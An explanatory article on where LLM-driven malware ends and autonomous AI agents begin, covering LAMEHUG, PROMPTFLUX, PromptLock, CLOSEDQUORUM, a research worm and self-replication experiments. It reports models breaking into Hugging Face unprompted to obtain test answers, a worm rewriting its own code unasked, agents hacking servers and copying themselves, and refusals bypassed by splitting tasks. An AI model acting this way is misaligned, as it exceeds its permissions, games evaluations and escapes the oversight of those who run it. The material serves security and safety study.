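# Where the line falls between adaptive malware and autonomous AI agents

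## Malware, language models and agents

Adaptive malware is malicious software that changes its code or behaviour while it runs. An autonomous AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop so that it can work through a task of many steps with little human direction. Security researchers had little reason to compare the two until about 2025, when attackers and academics began connecting malware to language models and AI developers began building agents that could break into computers.

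ESET (2025), a security company, reported discovering PromptLock, ransomware that uses a language model to write its scripts as it runs. It was a university prototype, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Nobody had told them to attack that company. PromptLock is hostile by design, but the only AI involved is a general-purpose model that somebody else built. The OpenAI agent is entirely an AI product that nobody designed as a weapon against Hugging Face. It is not obvious whether a rule about AI safety should cover the ransomware, the agent or both.

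### Malware and where its decisions come from

Malware is software made to act on a computer against its owner's interests. A keylogger, for example, records what someone types and sends the passwords to a stranger. A program can be malware even if its author meant well. In 2003, a program called Welchia spread across Windows machines, installed Microsoft's security updates on them and rebooted them. Security experts class it as malware because the owners had not agreed to any of this.

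Welchia was a worm, which is malware that copies itself from machine to machine. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the best-known early worm in November 1988. It carried no instructions to damage anything, but just by spreading it disrupted what people at the time guessed was a tenth of the computers on the internet.

Ransomware makes the files on a device unusable by encrypting them, and the attackers then demand money to decrypt them. They often also threaten to sell or leak stolen data, according to *Ransomware 101*, a guide from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. A program can be more than one kind of malware, as with WannaCry, a ransomware worm that spread worldwide in 2017.

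A command-and-control server is the computer attackers use to direct machines they have already compromised. The operator of a botnet, a network of infected devices, can use one to order thousands of devices to flood a website with traffic. Attackers commonly try to make these commands resemble normal network traffic, according to *Command And Control*, an entry in the catalogue of security techniques published by MITRE, a US non-profit.

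In conventional malware, either the author writes the decisions into the code in advance or an operator sends them through a server while the malware runs. Defenders have built their methods around both. Antivirus software recognises code that analysts have seen before, and the police or a hosting company can take the server offline, leaving the infected machines without orders. A language model adds a third source of decisions, which are neither fixed in the code nor made by a person, and this causes most of the difficulty with classification.

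### Models, harnesses and agents

A large language model (LLM), such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, takes text as input and produces text as output. By itself, a model has no memory between requests and cannot act on a computer. It can write a command, but another program has to run it. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), Hugging Face's glossary for people who build such systems, says the model "answers one prompt and stops".

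Most people use the strongest models through a provider's interface. The model runs on the provider's servers, and other programs send it requests over the internet. For example, a shop's customer-service chatbot might pass each question to OpenAI and display the reply. The provider can monitor the requests, refuse some of them and close the account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, which are the numbers set in training that determine the model's answers, and run it on their own hardware. The developer then has none of these controls. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes open-weight models.

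Malware that depends on an outside AI service is easy to disrupt because the provider can suspend the attacker's account, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts from over 30 countries helped to prepare. With a capable open-weight model, attackers can instead use AI offline, where no provider sees it. The report judged in February 2026 that models were still too large to pack inside the malware itself, so the malware has to reach a model running elsewhere, on a commercial service or a machine the attacker controls.

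Who runs a language model can matter more than who made it, because the host can cut off an attacker's access even when the model is open. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used a tool called PROMPTSTEAL against Ukrainian targets. The tool queried an open model through Hugging Face's service, according to Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) in *When AI Agents Attack*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe.

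The harness is the ordinary software around a model that gives it memory, tools and instructions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses Claude Code, the company's programming tool, as its example. When the model's output contains a request to open a file, the harness opens the file and puts the contents into the next prompt. Some engineers reserve "harness" for the code that runs this loop and call the instructions and tool descriptions "scaffolding"; others, including Anthropic, treat the two words as synonyms. The broad sense, in which everything except the model is harness, is enough for classification.

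An agent is a language model in a loop that plans, uses tools, observes the result and chooses the next step. A coding agent fixing a bug, for example, opens the relevant files, edits one, runs the tests and edits again if a test fails. Csernatoni and Pawlak point out that this design lets an agent chain dozens of actions without human input, so its activity looks more like a continuing campaign than a single scripted exploit.

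People define agents by their parts or by their behaviour, and the two kinds of definition do not always cover the same things. Hugging Face reports that engineers commonly define an agent as a model plus a harness. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead defines an agent as something that adaptively performs complex tasks, uses tools and interacts with its environment to pursue goals, with little or no human oversight.

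The boundary between malware that calls a language model and an autonomous agent is a matter of degree, and it depends on how much of the sequence of steps the malware's author fixed in advance. A program may request one script, run it and never send the result back, so there is no loop and the model chooses nothing after its first answer. Another program might return every result to the model and let it pick each step, and it would be hard to deny that this one is an agent. Defining the harness as everything except the model seems too broad, because either program would then be a harness and would make an agent when combined with its model.

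### Three roles for AI in an attack

AI-assisted malware is written with the help of AI but neither contains nor calls AI when it runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one case in which a ransomware group known as APT INC deployed a data-destroying script that a language model had "likely" written. Such hedging is typical because analysts can seldom tell from finished code who or what wrote it. The report also found that the available incident reports and threat intelligence are rarely enough to attribute a trend in attacks to AI with confidence. An analyst who takes such a program apart finds ordinary malware. If an AI company has any record of its AI's involvement, it is an old conversation on the company's servers.

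LLM-driven malware queries a model while it runs and acts on the answer. Google's threat researchers have described a shift towards such malware from attackers merely using chatbots to work faster. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) gives two of Google's examples, PROMPTSTEAL and PROMPTFLUX, which generate commands and code during execution. A person still launches the malware and sets its purpose. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), the paper behind PromptLock, describes the division of labour in that design: "while the adversary initiates, the LLM autonomously orchestrates". Here the AI does leave traces on the victim's machine, because the program has to contain its plain-language requests to the model and some means of reaching it. As of February 2026, the international experts still called such malware experimental.

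AI can also conduct the attack itself. An agent looks for a way into the target, tries it, reads the result and continues, with or without human supervision. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used its Claude models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of an intrusion campaign, with people involved only at critical decision points. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Such an attack need not involve malware, since an agent can carry out much of an intrusion with stolen passwords and ordinary administrative tools.

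Evidence on this last role has quickly become outdated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recorded no real-world case of a general-purpose AI system carrying out an attack from beginning to end. It attributed this to agents losing track of what they had done, issuing irrelevant commands and failing to recover from simple errors without help. Within months, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion, the first model to do so. Csernatoni and Pawlak note, however, that it struggled against a hardened and actively defended network. OpenAI's disclosure followed in July and concerned a real company's production systems.

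Csernatoni and Pawlak distinguish AI-assisted tools, which execute predefined instructions while a person drives the operation, from agentic systems, which choose their own actions and adjust to the outcome. LLM-driven malware fits neither category well. No person drives it once it is running, and not all of its instructions are predefined, but it may follow a fixed sequence in which the model only fills in the steps. It needs its own category because a rule that clearly covers agents, or clearly excludes AI-written code, may leave it unclear whether LLM-driven malware is covered.

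One operation can also combine the roles. An agent that has entered a network might write malware and leave it there, and that malware might itself call a model. Investigators may later recover only the malware.

### Three kinds of safety regime

Criminal law already covers the people behind most such attacks. Morris became the first person convicted under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, and a prosecutor can charge someone who deploys ransomware without deciding whether the software counts as AI. AI safety regimes, by contrast, aim to expose harm that AI contributes to and to place obligations on those who build or supply it. Their coverage depends on how they define an AI system, an incident or a dangerous capability.

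Public incident databases collect reports of events in which AI caused harm or plausibly could have, so that researchers and officials can learn from them. They are not binding on anyone. Legislation imposes duties, including duties to report certain events to the authorities. The EU AI Act binds companies that supply AI in the European Union and many that use it there, while state laws in California, New York and Illinois bind the developers of the most advanced models. Companies' risk frameworks set out how a developer will test its models and what safeguards it will add as they become more capable. On their own, these frameworks bind only the company that wrote them.

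Database editors start with an event and ask whether AI played a part in it. Legislators mostly start with a product or a company. Risk frameworks are based on what a model can do in tests, often before anyone outside its developer has used it. A single intrusion can therefore count under one regime and go unrecorded under another, even if everyone applies the rules correctly.

The regimes also overlap in places. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several other companies have signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary companion to the AI Act. Signatories commit to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU AI Office, which oversees the largest models.

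The most prominent company frameworks are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. They use "if-then" commitments, which require a company to strengthen its safeguards if a model reaches a stated level of ability in a dangerous field, called a capability threshold. The law firm Trowers, summarizing the international report, counts 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. It is uncertain how well the frameworks work, because they have had little outside review and companies have kept their voluntary commitments unevenly.

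## Adaptation: malware that changes while it runs

Malware can change in three ways while it runs. It can change its form, so that two copies with the same function look different to antivirus software. It can choose among options that its author built in, for example by staying dormant on most machines and attacking only a few. It can carry out instructions that were not in the program when it arrived. Malware has been able to change its form and choose among built-in options for decades without machine learning. Language models make the most difference to the third kind of change, because new instructions used to require a person at a command-and-control server.

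### Adaptation without machine learning

A virus is malware that copies itself into other programs. In 1990 an American programmer, Mark Washburn, wrote one called 1260 to show that antivirus companies could not rely on searching files for a known sequence of bytes. It encrypted most of its code differently in each copy and varied the short routine that decrypted it. Programmers call such code polymorphic. The decrypted code was the same in every copy, so antivirus companies learned to let a suspicious program decrypt itself inside a simulated computer and then look for the part that never changed. Simile, a virus from 2002, had no such part because it rewrote its whole body each time it copied itself. About nine tenths of its code did this rewriting.

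Conficker, a worm that began spreading across Windows machines in November 2008, used a built-in formula to change where it looked for orders each day. Defenders could have blocked a single fixed address, so each infected machine instead used the date to calculate a list of 250 domain names and tried them in turn. The attackers could calculate the same list and had to register only one of the names. When defenders worked out the formula and began registering the names first, the attackers released a version that generated 50,000 a day. Anyone with the formula could predict the worm's behavior years ahead.

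Adaptation is therefore a poor test for AI. A rule that treated all adaptive software as AI would cover a virus from 1990.

### DeepLocker and BlackMamba

IBM researchers presented a prototype called DeepLocker at the Black Hat security conference in August 2018. They encrypted the WannaCry ransomware and hid it in a working video-conferencing program. A neural network examined webcam images, and its output supplied the correct decryption key only when the intended victim's face appeared. On anyone else's computer, the program just made video calls. An analyst who obtained the file could not easily tell from the network whose face would trigger the ransomware, or decrypt the ransomware to see what it did.

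Malware had been locked to specific targets before DeepLocker. Gauss, spyware that the security company Kaspersky described in 2012, had an encrypted section whose key came from the configuration of the intended victim's computer, and analysts failed to open it. DeepLocker needed a neural network because it identified its victim by face, and a face varies too much between images for an exact match. The network determined only whether to attack, since DeepLocker's designers had already chosen the victim and the ransomware.

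DeepLocker could carry its AI inside the malicious file because a network that recognises faces can be small. BlackMamba, which the security company HYAS demonstrated in 2023, used a language model far too large to include in the file. The program arrived without its harmful part, a keylogger. When it ran, it requested the keylogger's code from an OpenAI model and executed the response in memory, so the code could differ every time. *Ransomware 3.0*, the New York University paper behind PromptLock, notes that HYAS did not evaluate the prototype's performance, so it is unclear how often the generated code worked.

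BlackMamba carried out instructions that were not in the original file. But it always requested a keylogger, so the changes from run to run were mostly in the wording of the code. In that respect it was closer to the polymorphic viruses of the 1990s than to a program that selects its next action.

### LAMEHUG

LAMEHUG, malware used in an espionage operation, relied on the same technique. Ukraine's government computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, disclosed it on 17 July 2025 in the advisory *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector using the LAMEHUG software* (2025). A week earlier, the team had received reports of suspicious emails to executive government authorities, according to the security news site The Hacker News (2025). The senders used compromised accounts and posed as ministry officials. The attached archive contained three variants of LAMEHUG, one with the name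 of an AI image generator.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) states that the malware it calls PROMPTSTEAL is the one CERT-UA reported as LAMEHUG. Both names refer to a program that queried the same model through the same service, so a list that includes both counts it twice. Google called it the first malware it had observed querying a language model in live operations.

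LAMEHUG's author fixed nearly everything in advance. The program contained plain-language requests for commands that would collect details of the computer and its network, and copy documents from the user's main folders. The author also decided where to save the results and which server to send them to. A language model supplied only the Windows commands, each on a single line. LAMEHUG used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud, and reached it through Hugging Face. Google thinks the attackers probably used stolen credentials for the service. MITRE ATT&CK's entry on LAMEHUG describes the same division of work.

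The requests that Google published contain nothing specific to the victim, and LAMEHUG ran the answers without checking them. It sent the stolen files to the attackers and returned nothing to the model. A competent programmer could have written the commands into the program beforehand. The attackers may have used a model to keep recognisable commands out of the file, or they may have been experimenting. LAMEHUG is LLM-driven malware, but it barely adapts, because the model could not respond to what the program found.

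CERT-UA attributed the attack to APT28, the Russian state hacking group, with medium confidence. It did not give its reasons, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya noted in *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025). Google Threat Intelligence Group names APT28 without qualification, but its account of the program does not explain the attribution either. The agreement between the two organisations lends the attribution some support, but outsiders cannot check the evidence.

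### PROMPTFLUX

Google found PROMPTFLUX in early June 2025. Its main function was to ask Google's Gemini model to rewrite its source code so that antivirus software would not recognise it, and one version was meant to do this every hour. The prompt told Gemini to keep the decoy program, the Gemini access key and the rewriting function in each rewrite. Like Simile, PROMPTFLUX changes its form, but its author needed only a few sentences of English and a Google account to do what had required Simile's author to build an elaborate rewriting engine.

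PROMPTFLUX probably never worked as intended. In samples that Google Threat Intelligence Group examined, its author had switched off the function that would have replaced its old code with new code. Google judged that the program was still in development and could not compromise a victim's device or network. Google then disabled the accounts and other assets connected with the program.

### PromptLock

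ESET announced PromptLock in August 2025 as the first known AI-powered ransomware. It had found Windows and Linux versions on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning, but had not seen the program used in an attack. ESET learned of the program's academic origin two days after the announcement, according to NYU Tandon, New York University's engineering school. On 3 September, ESET added, more cautiously, that the university's prototype "closely resembles" its samples. The samples appeared to lack a working form of the data-destroying function that the university tested, so they may have come from an earlier version.

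The prototype works through four phases in a fixed order: it surveys the machine, picks out sensitive files, attacks them and writes a ransom note. For each task, the program contains a fixed request in English. The model replies with a script in Lua, a small programming language, and the program runs it. For most scripts, the program then sends the model a record of what happened to check whether the script worked. If it failed, the model suggests a correction and tries again. Each phase also passes its results to the next, so later requests include a description of the victim's machine and a list of its files. LAMEHUG sent the model neither a record of what happened nor details of the victim's machine.

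Before the attack phase, the model chooses whether to steal, encrypt or destroy the files. The researchers wrote the request for each option in advance, and for encryption they also chose the cipher and supplied an outline of the code. The model therefore only chooses among these three options, selects the files and writes scripts that fit the machine.

The researchers tested two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, because commercial providers block requests related to ransomware and suspend the accounts that send them. The models took up about 14 and 65 gigabytes and ran on a separate computer with two powerful graphics processors. The victim machines were a Windows personal computer, a Linux company server and a Raspberry Pi (a cheap single-board computer), which stood in for an industrial controller. For each kind of machine, the researchers prepared ten sets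 of 200 to 500 files and planted ten sensitive files among them.

| Result in the *Ransomware 3.0* tests | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Planted files found when listing the disk | 98% | 98% |
| Sensitive files correctly identified, all machines | 63% | 69% |
| Sensitive files correctly identified, controller only | 38% | 48% |
| Runs in which it read the files' contents: personal computer, server, controller | 90%, 100%, 90% | 20%, 10%, 40% |
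| Runs with successful theft, personal computer | 50% | 70% |
| Runs with successful encryption, server | 80% | 90% |
| Runs with successful destruction, controller | 90% | 100% |
| Runs with a usable ransom note | 100% | 100% |

The theft figures are slightly uncertain because the overall rate of 65 per cent given in the paper's text is not the average of the two models' results.

The larger model did badly at reading the files because it often refused. In one closely monitored run, it refused several requests because they would expose private data, but then wrote the code that encrypted nine of the ten sensitive files. The researchers had worded each request as an ordinary programming task, without any special technique to get around the model's safeguards, and the model never received the whole plan. Refusing individual requests gave little protection because the program went on to its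 next task.

Although the smaller model had an 80 per cent success rate for encryption, only one of its eight successful runs implemented the cipher correctly. An attacker could allow for most of the mistakes when decrypting, but *Ransomware 3.0* acknowledges that in rare cases the files might be unrecoverable. That risk matters to a criminal whose business depends on victims believing they will get their files back.

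Both models nearly always chose the attack that the researchers considered right for the machine: theft on the personal computer, encryption on the server and destruction on the controller. The one exception was a run in which the smaller model chose both theft and encryption for a server. This was not a hard test, because there were only three options and the machines were obviously different. The experiments also began on machines that were already infected, and the prototype did not break in, spread to other computers or try to gain greater privileges.

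The experiments show that a model can keep a multi-step attack going on one machine without human supervision. A complete run used about 23,000 tokens, the fragments of text that providers charge by. That would have cost about $0.70 at GPT-5 prices, and the researchers argue that such low costs could make it profitable to extort people who were previously not worth a criminal's time.

### Malware that asks what to do next

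Two programs that researchers described in 2026 use a language model to choose actions as well as to write code. PROMPTSPY is an Android backdoor, malware that gives an attacker hidden access to a device. It sends Gemini a goal and a description of the phone's screen, and Gemini returns the next tap or swipe. ESET, which discovered PROMPTSPY, reported that it used this ability to keep itself running. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) adds that another part of the program supplies the goal, so the same design could serve other purposes. PROMPTSPY still has a conventional command-and-control server, through which its operators can replace the access keys for Gemini if Google cancels them.

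CLOSEDQUORUM hands more of the human operator's role to AI models. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026), a report for the security research group Cisco Talos, describes it as Windows malware that has up to four commercial models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini) vote on each decision, then carries out the action with the most votes. It has no built-in way for a person to give it orders once it is running, and it can continue if one of the services is unavailable, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). Talos worked this out by reading the code. The publicly circulating version had placeholders instead of access keys, so Talos never saw the whole system operate.

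LAMEHUG and CLOSEDQUORUM give their models different kinds of freedom. LAMEHUG's model could write any command, but only for tasks that the malware's author had set. The models in CLOSEDQUORUM decide the order of events, but they have to choose from a limited set of actions. Fetterman considers this restriction a useful illustration of how attackers can make a model act independently by reducing one phase of an attack to a small set of choices. PromptLock is between the two, with a fixed order of phases and considerable freedom within each.

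In every one of these programs, a person chose the purpose, such as stealing passwords or extorting money, before the model received its first request. The models wrote commands, judged which files were valuable, selected a form of attack or picked the next action. The developers also decided what the models would see, which options they would have and what the program would do with their answers. CLOSEDQUORUM leaves the most to its models, but its purpose is to steal login details and cryptocurrency however they vote.

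### Use in real attacks

Much of the discussion of AI-enabled malware is about programs that have never had a victim. In November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group listed five programs with new AI features and said three had been seen in operations. One of the three, FRUITSHELL, contains text intended to mislead the AI tools that defenders use to analyse malware, but does not query a model itself. The other two, PROMPTSTEAL (also called LAMEHUG) and QUIETVAULT, do query one. QUIETVAULT steals software developers' credentials and uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more secrets. Its operators therefore need no AI account of their own, and if an AI company sees the requests, they probably appear to come from a legitimate customer.

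The largest published count for 2026 comes from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026) reports that Unit 42 analysed 405 samples of malware connected with AI and found only 12 on customers' machines. The company's products blocked every attempt to deliver a sample to a customer. About 97 per cent of the samples existed only on VirusTotal or in sandboxes, the isolated systems in which analysts run suspicious files. Most of the collection was demonstration code, security tests and researchers' own submissions.

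The 405 samples include malware that pretends to be an AI product and malware that an AI helped to write. At most 12 of the samples that reached customers were LLM-driven, and the true number could be much lower. But the count covers only one company's customers and excludes malware that nobody had connected with AI.

McBroom concludes that existing products catch AI-enabled malware because AI "changes how the code is authored, not how it executes". The New York University researchers had warned that ransomware like theirs would make traditional defences ineffective. The disagreement is smaller than it looks. The university's argument is strongest against antivirus software that recognises known files, since no two of the generated scripts were identical. Unit 42 relied largely on products that watch what a program does, and the university researchers also recommend monitoring access to sensitive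 files. But McBroom's remark about execution fits AI-written code better than it fits a program like CLOSEDQUORUM, and Palo Alto Networks sells the products Unit 42 relied on.

Fetterman, of Cisco Talos, expected a boom in such malware after LAMEHUG appeared, but about a year later there were only roughly nine named families, including some research prototypes, TechSpot reports. He found about 20 more samples while developing CAIRN, a toolkit that searches for traces of AI use such as stored requests and the addresses of AI services. That number is not a count of LLM-driven malware either, because *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) defines "AI-integrated malware" to include programs that attack AI systems as well as those that use them.

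It is unclear whether the programs from 2026 have been used in real attacks. Talos has not confirmed that anyone has deployed CLOSEDQUORUM, although it linked the developer to posts about credit-card fraud on criminal forums, which suggests a more serious purpose than research. Google described what PROMPTSPY can do but did not describe a victim. It disabled the assets behind the program and found no apps containing it in its official store. LAMEHUG therefore remains the best-documented case of LLM-driven malware in a real attack, more than a year after CERT-UA reported it.

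Examples of AI-written malware are easier to find in ordinary intrusions. In June 2026 an attacker used stolen credentials to enter a company's network and ran a script to map its users and computers, according to SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026). The security company Huntress concluded that a language model had written the script, partly because its design was needlessly elaborate and its output was colourful. The model appears to have done its work before the attack began.

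Attackers have also started to run agents themselves. By September 2026, Google was reporting agent-based workflows in live operations (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*). In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group had described a suspected Chinese group that used two ready-made agent tools against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Attackers' ability to run agents directly may partly explain why LLM-driven malware has stayed rare. They can keep the agent on a separate computer and direct it at a victim over the network, without having to leave a program on the victim's machine that contains its requests and the keys to an AI account.

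## Autonomy: worms that plan their own attacks

People usually call an attack autonomous when nobody is directing it. A program can manage without direction for quite different reasons, so it helps to split autonomy into five abilities:

- choosing the next step in light of what the last one produced
- choosing the target
- devising the method, which means working out how to get into a particular machine
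- obtaining the computing power it needs
- continuing after the operator has gone

WannaCry, the ransomware worm of 2017, needed no operator and chose its own targets by trying other machines on the local network and random addresses on the internet. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) notes that within days the worm had encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems and disrupted the UK's National Health Service. But WannaCry contained no intelligence. It relied on a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, and it did the same thing on every machine. Most copies stopped working when a researcher registered a web address that the code checked before it ran.

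Running unattended therefore does not make a program an AI agent, and an agent can still rely on people for some decisions. In the campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, Claude did most of the work and people made the critical decisions.

A language model can supply a worm's next step and method, which WannaCry's author had to fix in advance. But a worm that plans with a language model needs somewhere to run the model, while an ordinary worm like WannaCry can run on almost any machine it infects.

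Researchers have mostly studied this problem as "self-replication", the ability of an AI system to set up working copies of itself. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues) divides it into acquiring resources, copying a model's parameters (its "weights") out of where they are stored, getting the model running on new hardware, and keeping access to that hardware. None of the five models tested could complete the whole process, although the models were improving at parts of it. The UK's AI Security Institute, which published the benchmark, warned that a model that passed every separate test might still fail to replicate from start to finish. Experiments in 2026 tested much longer parts of the process in one go.

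### A worm that finds its own way in

Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, reported in June 2026 building a worm that plans its attacks with a language model. They used an open-weight model from 2025 without retraining it. The model runs on a single data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

The researchers released the worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, which stood in for a company's servers, workstations and internet-connected devices. They gave every machine at least one weakness. These included documented flaws in old software, among them the one WannaCry used, and mistakes such as default passwords. The worm started with no information about the network's layout or where the weaknesses were.

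The harness takes the model through eight phases, from scanning the network to starting a copy on a captured machine. PromptLock also has a fixed order of phases, but this worm has much more freedom within each one. The harness first prompts the model for a plan, then has it check the plan against what has already failed. The model picks a tool, the harness runs it, and the model summarises the result and judges whether the attack is making progress. After repeated failures, the harness makes the model try a different theory of how the machine might be vulnerable. If an attack reaches its step limit, the worm moves on to another machine.

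The harness gives the model a lot of help by looking up known vulnerabilities, supplying guidance that fits the situation and sharing any passwords that other copies have found. The researchers also wrote tools to install and start new copies, because the model kept making errors when it did this alone. The model steps in when these tools fail. Guan and colleagues think that earlier evaluations underrated small models by testing them with simpler harnesses. If they are right, company thresholds based on what a model can do in tests would be less reliable.

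Each of the 15 runs lasted seven days, with no human intervention. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained administrator-level control of 23.1 machines and started copies of itself on 20.4. The copies made further copies, for up to seven generations. The paper reports that the worm controlled 73.8 per cent of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 machines is 70 per cent. The higher figure appears to be 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities.

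The worm identified the weakness in 82 per cent of attempts but took control in only 44 per cent. In about two thirds of the failed break-ins, the model had found the right weakness and chosen a suitable technique, but the attack code was faulty. The worm spread as far as it did because its copies kept retrying difficult machines, and each new attempt could take a different approach.

It could also exploit flaws that became public after the model's training ended. On three machines with vulnerabilities disclosed in April and May 2026, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. It applied published information that the harness gave it, and did not discover the flaws itself. That is still a large change from WannaCry, whose author would have had to write and release a new version to exploit new flaws.

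The worm needs no account with an AI company, so no provider can cut it off by disabling its account, as Google did with the accounts behind PROMPTFLUX. It is supposed to install the model on any captured machine that has a GPU, and copies on weaker machines then send their requests there. The attacker pays nothing for each additional infection. Criminals have usually had to choose between tailoring an attack to one victim, which takes skilled labour, and spreading a standard attack widely. Guan and colleagues argue that a worm like theirs removes the need to choose.

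In the 15 runs, every request went to a shared pool because the researchers had only 30 GPUs for several simulated networks at once. The runs therefore did not test whether the worm could run on stolen computing power. In a separate test, the worm installed the model on a captured GPU machine and started a copy there in 69 per cent of 32 attempts. The paper calls the process self-sustaining, but it shows the worm spreading and seizing computing power in different experiments.

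The network was also far easier to attack than a well-run company's. It had no antivirus software, no active firewall and no defenders, and every machine could reach every other. The worm did nothing to hide because the researchers left out features that would have helped it. They also withheld details of the harness and its tools to make misuse harder, so outsiders cannot yet repeat the experiment. The researchers plan to publish the test network and let vetted colleagues apply for access to the worm.

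Several times, the worm rewrote its own code after an attack or an attempt to copy itself failed. Nobody had told it to do this. The researchers had placed their containment controls outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not change them.

This program is malware because it takes over computers without their owners' consent, and it is also an agent because its model plans each attack from what it observes. A definition that treats malware and agents as alternatives, or as two ends of one scale, would therefore misclassify it.

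### Copying the whole model

A month earlier, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could install a complete working model on a server it had broken into. The researchers, from Palisade Research, told each agent to get into a web server through a planted flaw, find login details, copy over a model and its harness, and start the model. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. Earlier replication experiments had given the agent access to the second machine from the start.

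| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copy, excluding refusals | Working copy, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0% | 0% |
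| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 33% | 15% |

The paper's headline rates exclude refusals. This is reasonable for the open-weight Qwen models, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away. It is less reasonable for Claude and GPT, which users cannot retrain as freely. Excluding refusals more than doubles GPT-5.4's rate.

Only the Qwen models copied their own weights. The weights of the Claude and GPT models are on their developers' servers, out of the agent's reach, so those models installed the largest Qwen model instead. The 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore measures its success at breaking into an easy target and setting up another developer's model. Even so, the improvement was fast, since Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, had managed 6 per cent.

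Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could continue the process. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with a single prompt. The model broke into a server in the United States and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland then reached a server in India. Each server had a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help, and the last copy was still working when the researchers ended the test.

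This agent devised its method, took the computing power it needed and continued alone, but it did not choose its targets. The researchers had set up each machine so that the same name always led to the next server. The flaws were easy to exploit, the servers had no defences, and each application stored login details in a place where real applications rarely keep them. Every target also needed a GPU with enough memory for the model. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle on the open internet would probably be finding such machines and getting into them.

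The prompt told the agents to replicate, so the experiment tested whether they could do it, not whether they would try unprompted. Air and colleagues note that the AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at replication in its own tests. This limitation hardly matters for malware, because an attacker would give the instruction, but it makes the study much weaker evidence that an AI system might escape on its own initiative.

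### Small models on cheap devices

If replication needs a data-centre GPU, relatively few machines can support it, and their owners have good reasons to watch them. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman concluded in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be months away from copying themselves across household devices. A worm of this kind would have no central point to shut off.

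A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine kinds of hardware the researchers tried. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the researchers also split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, each of which cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory. No single box could hold the model, but together they ran it at 0.39 tokens a second.

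At that speed, a 500-token answer, or a few paragraphs, takes more than 20 minutes. The Toronto worm made hundreds of requests for each target, and 200 answers of that length would take the TV boxes about three days. This roughly matches Zhou and Freeman's estimate that the number of infected devices would double every few days.

Much smaller models run faster but are less reliable. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) put a 1-billion-parameter model on a home computer with as much memory as one TV box and gave it a list of three devices to control. It tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

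The researchers tested spreading on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. They planted a worm on one machine and told it to find the others, copy itself to each and set up a working model there. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete the cycle, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. They did better at setting up a model when earlier copies had left them notes, and their success rate rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones.

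The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) describes two limits that the researchers acknowledged. Each imitation device had an open connection that required no login, so the worm never had to break in, and the results are an upper bound on what would happen with real devices. GLM-5.2, the model that planned the worm's spread, ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it, whereas the TV boxes ran a model but did not spread it.

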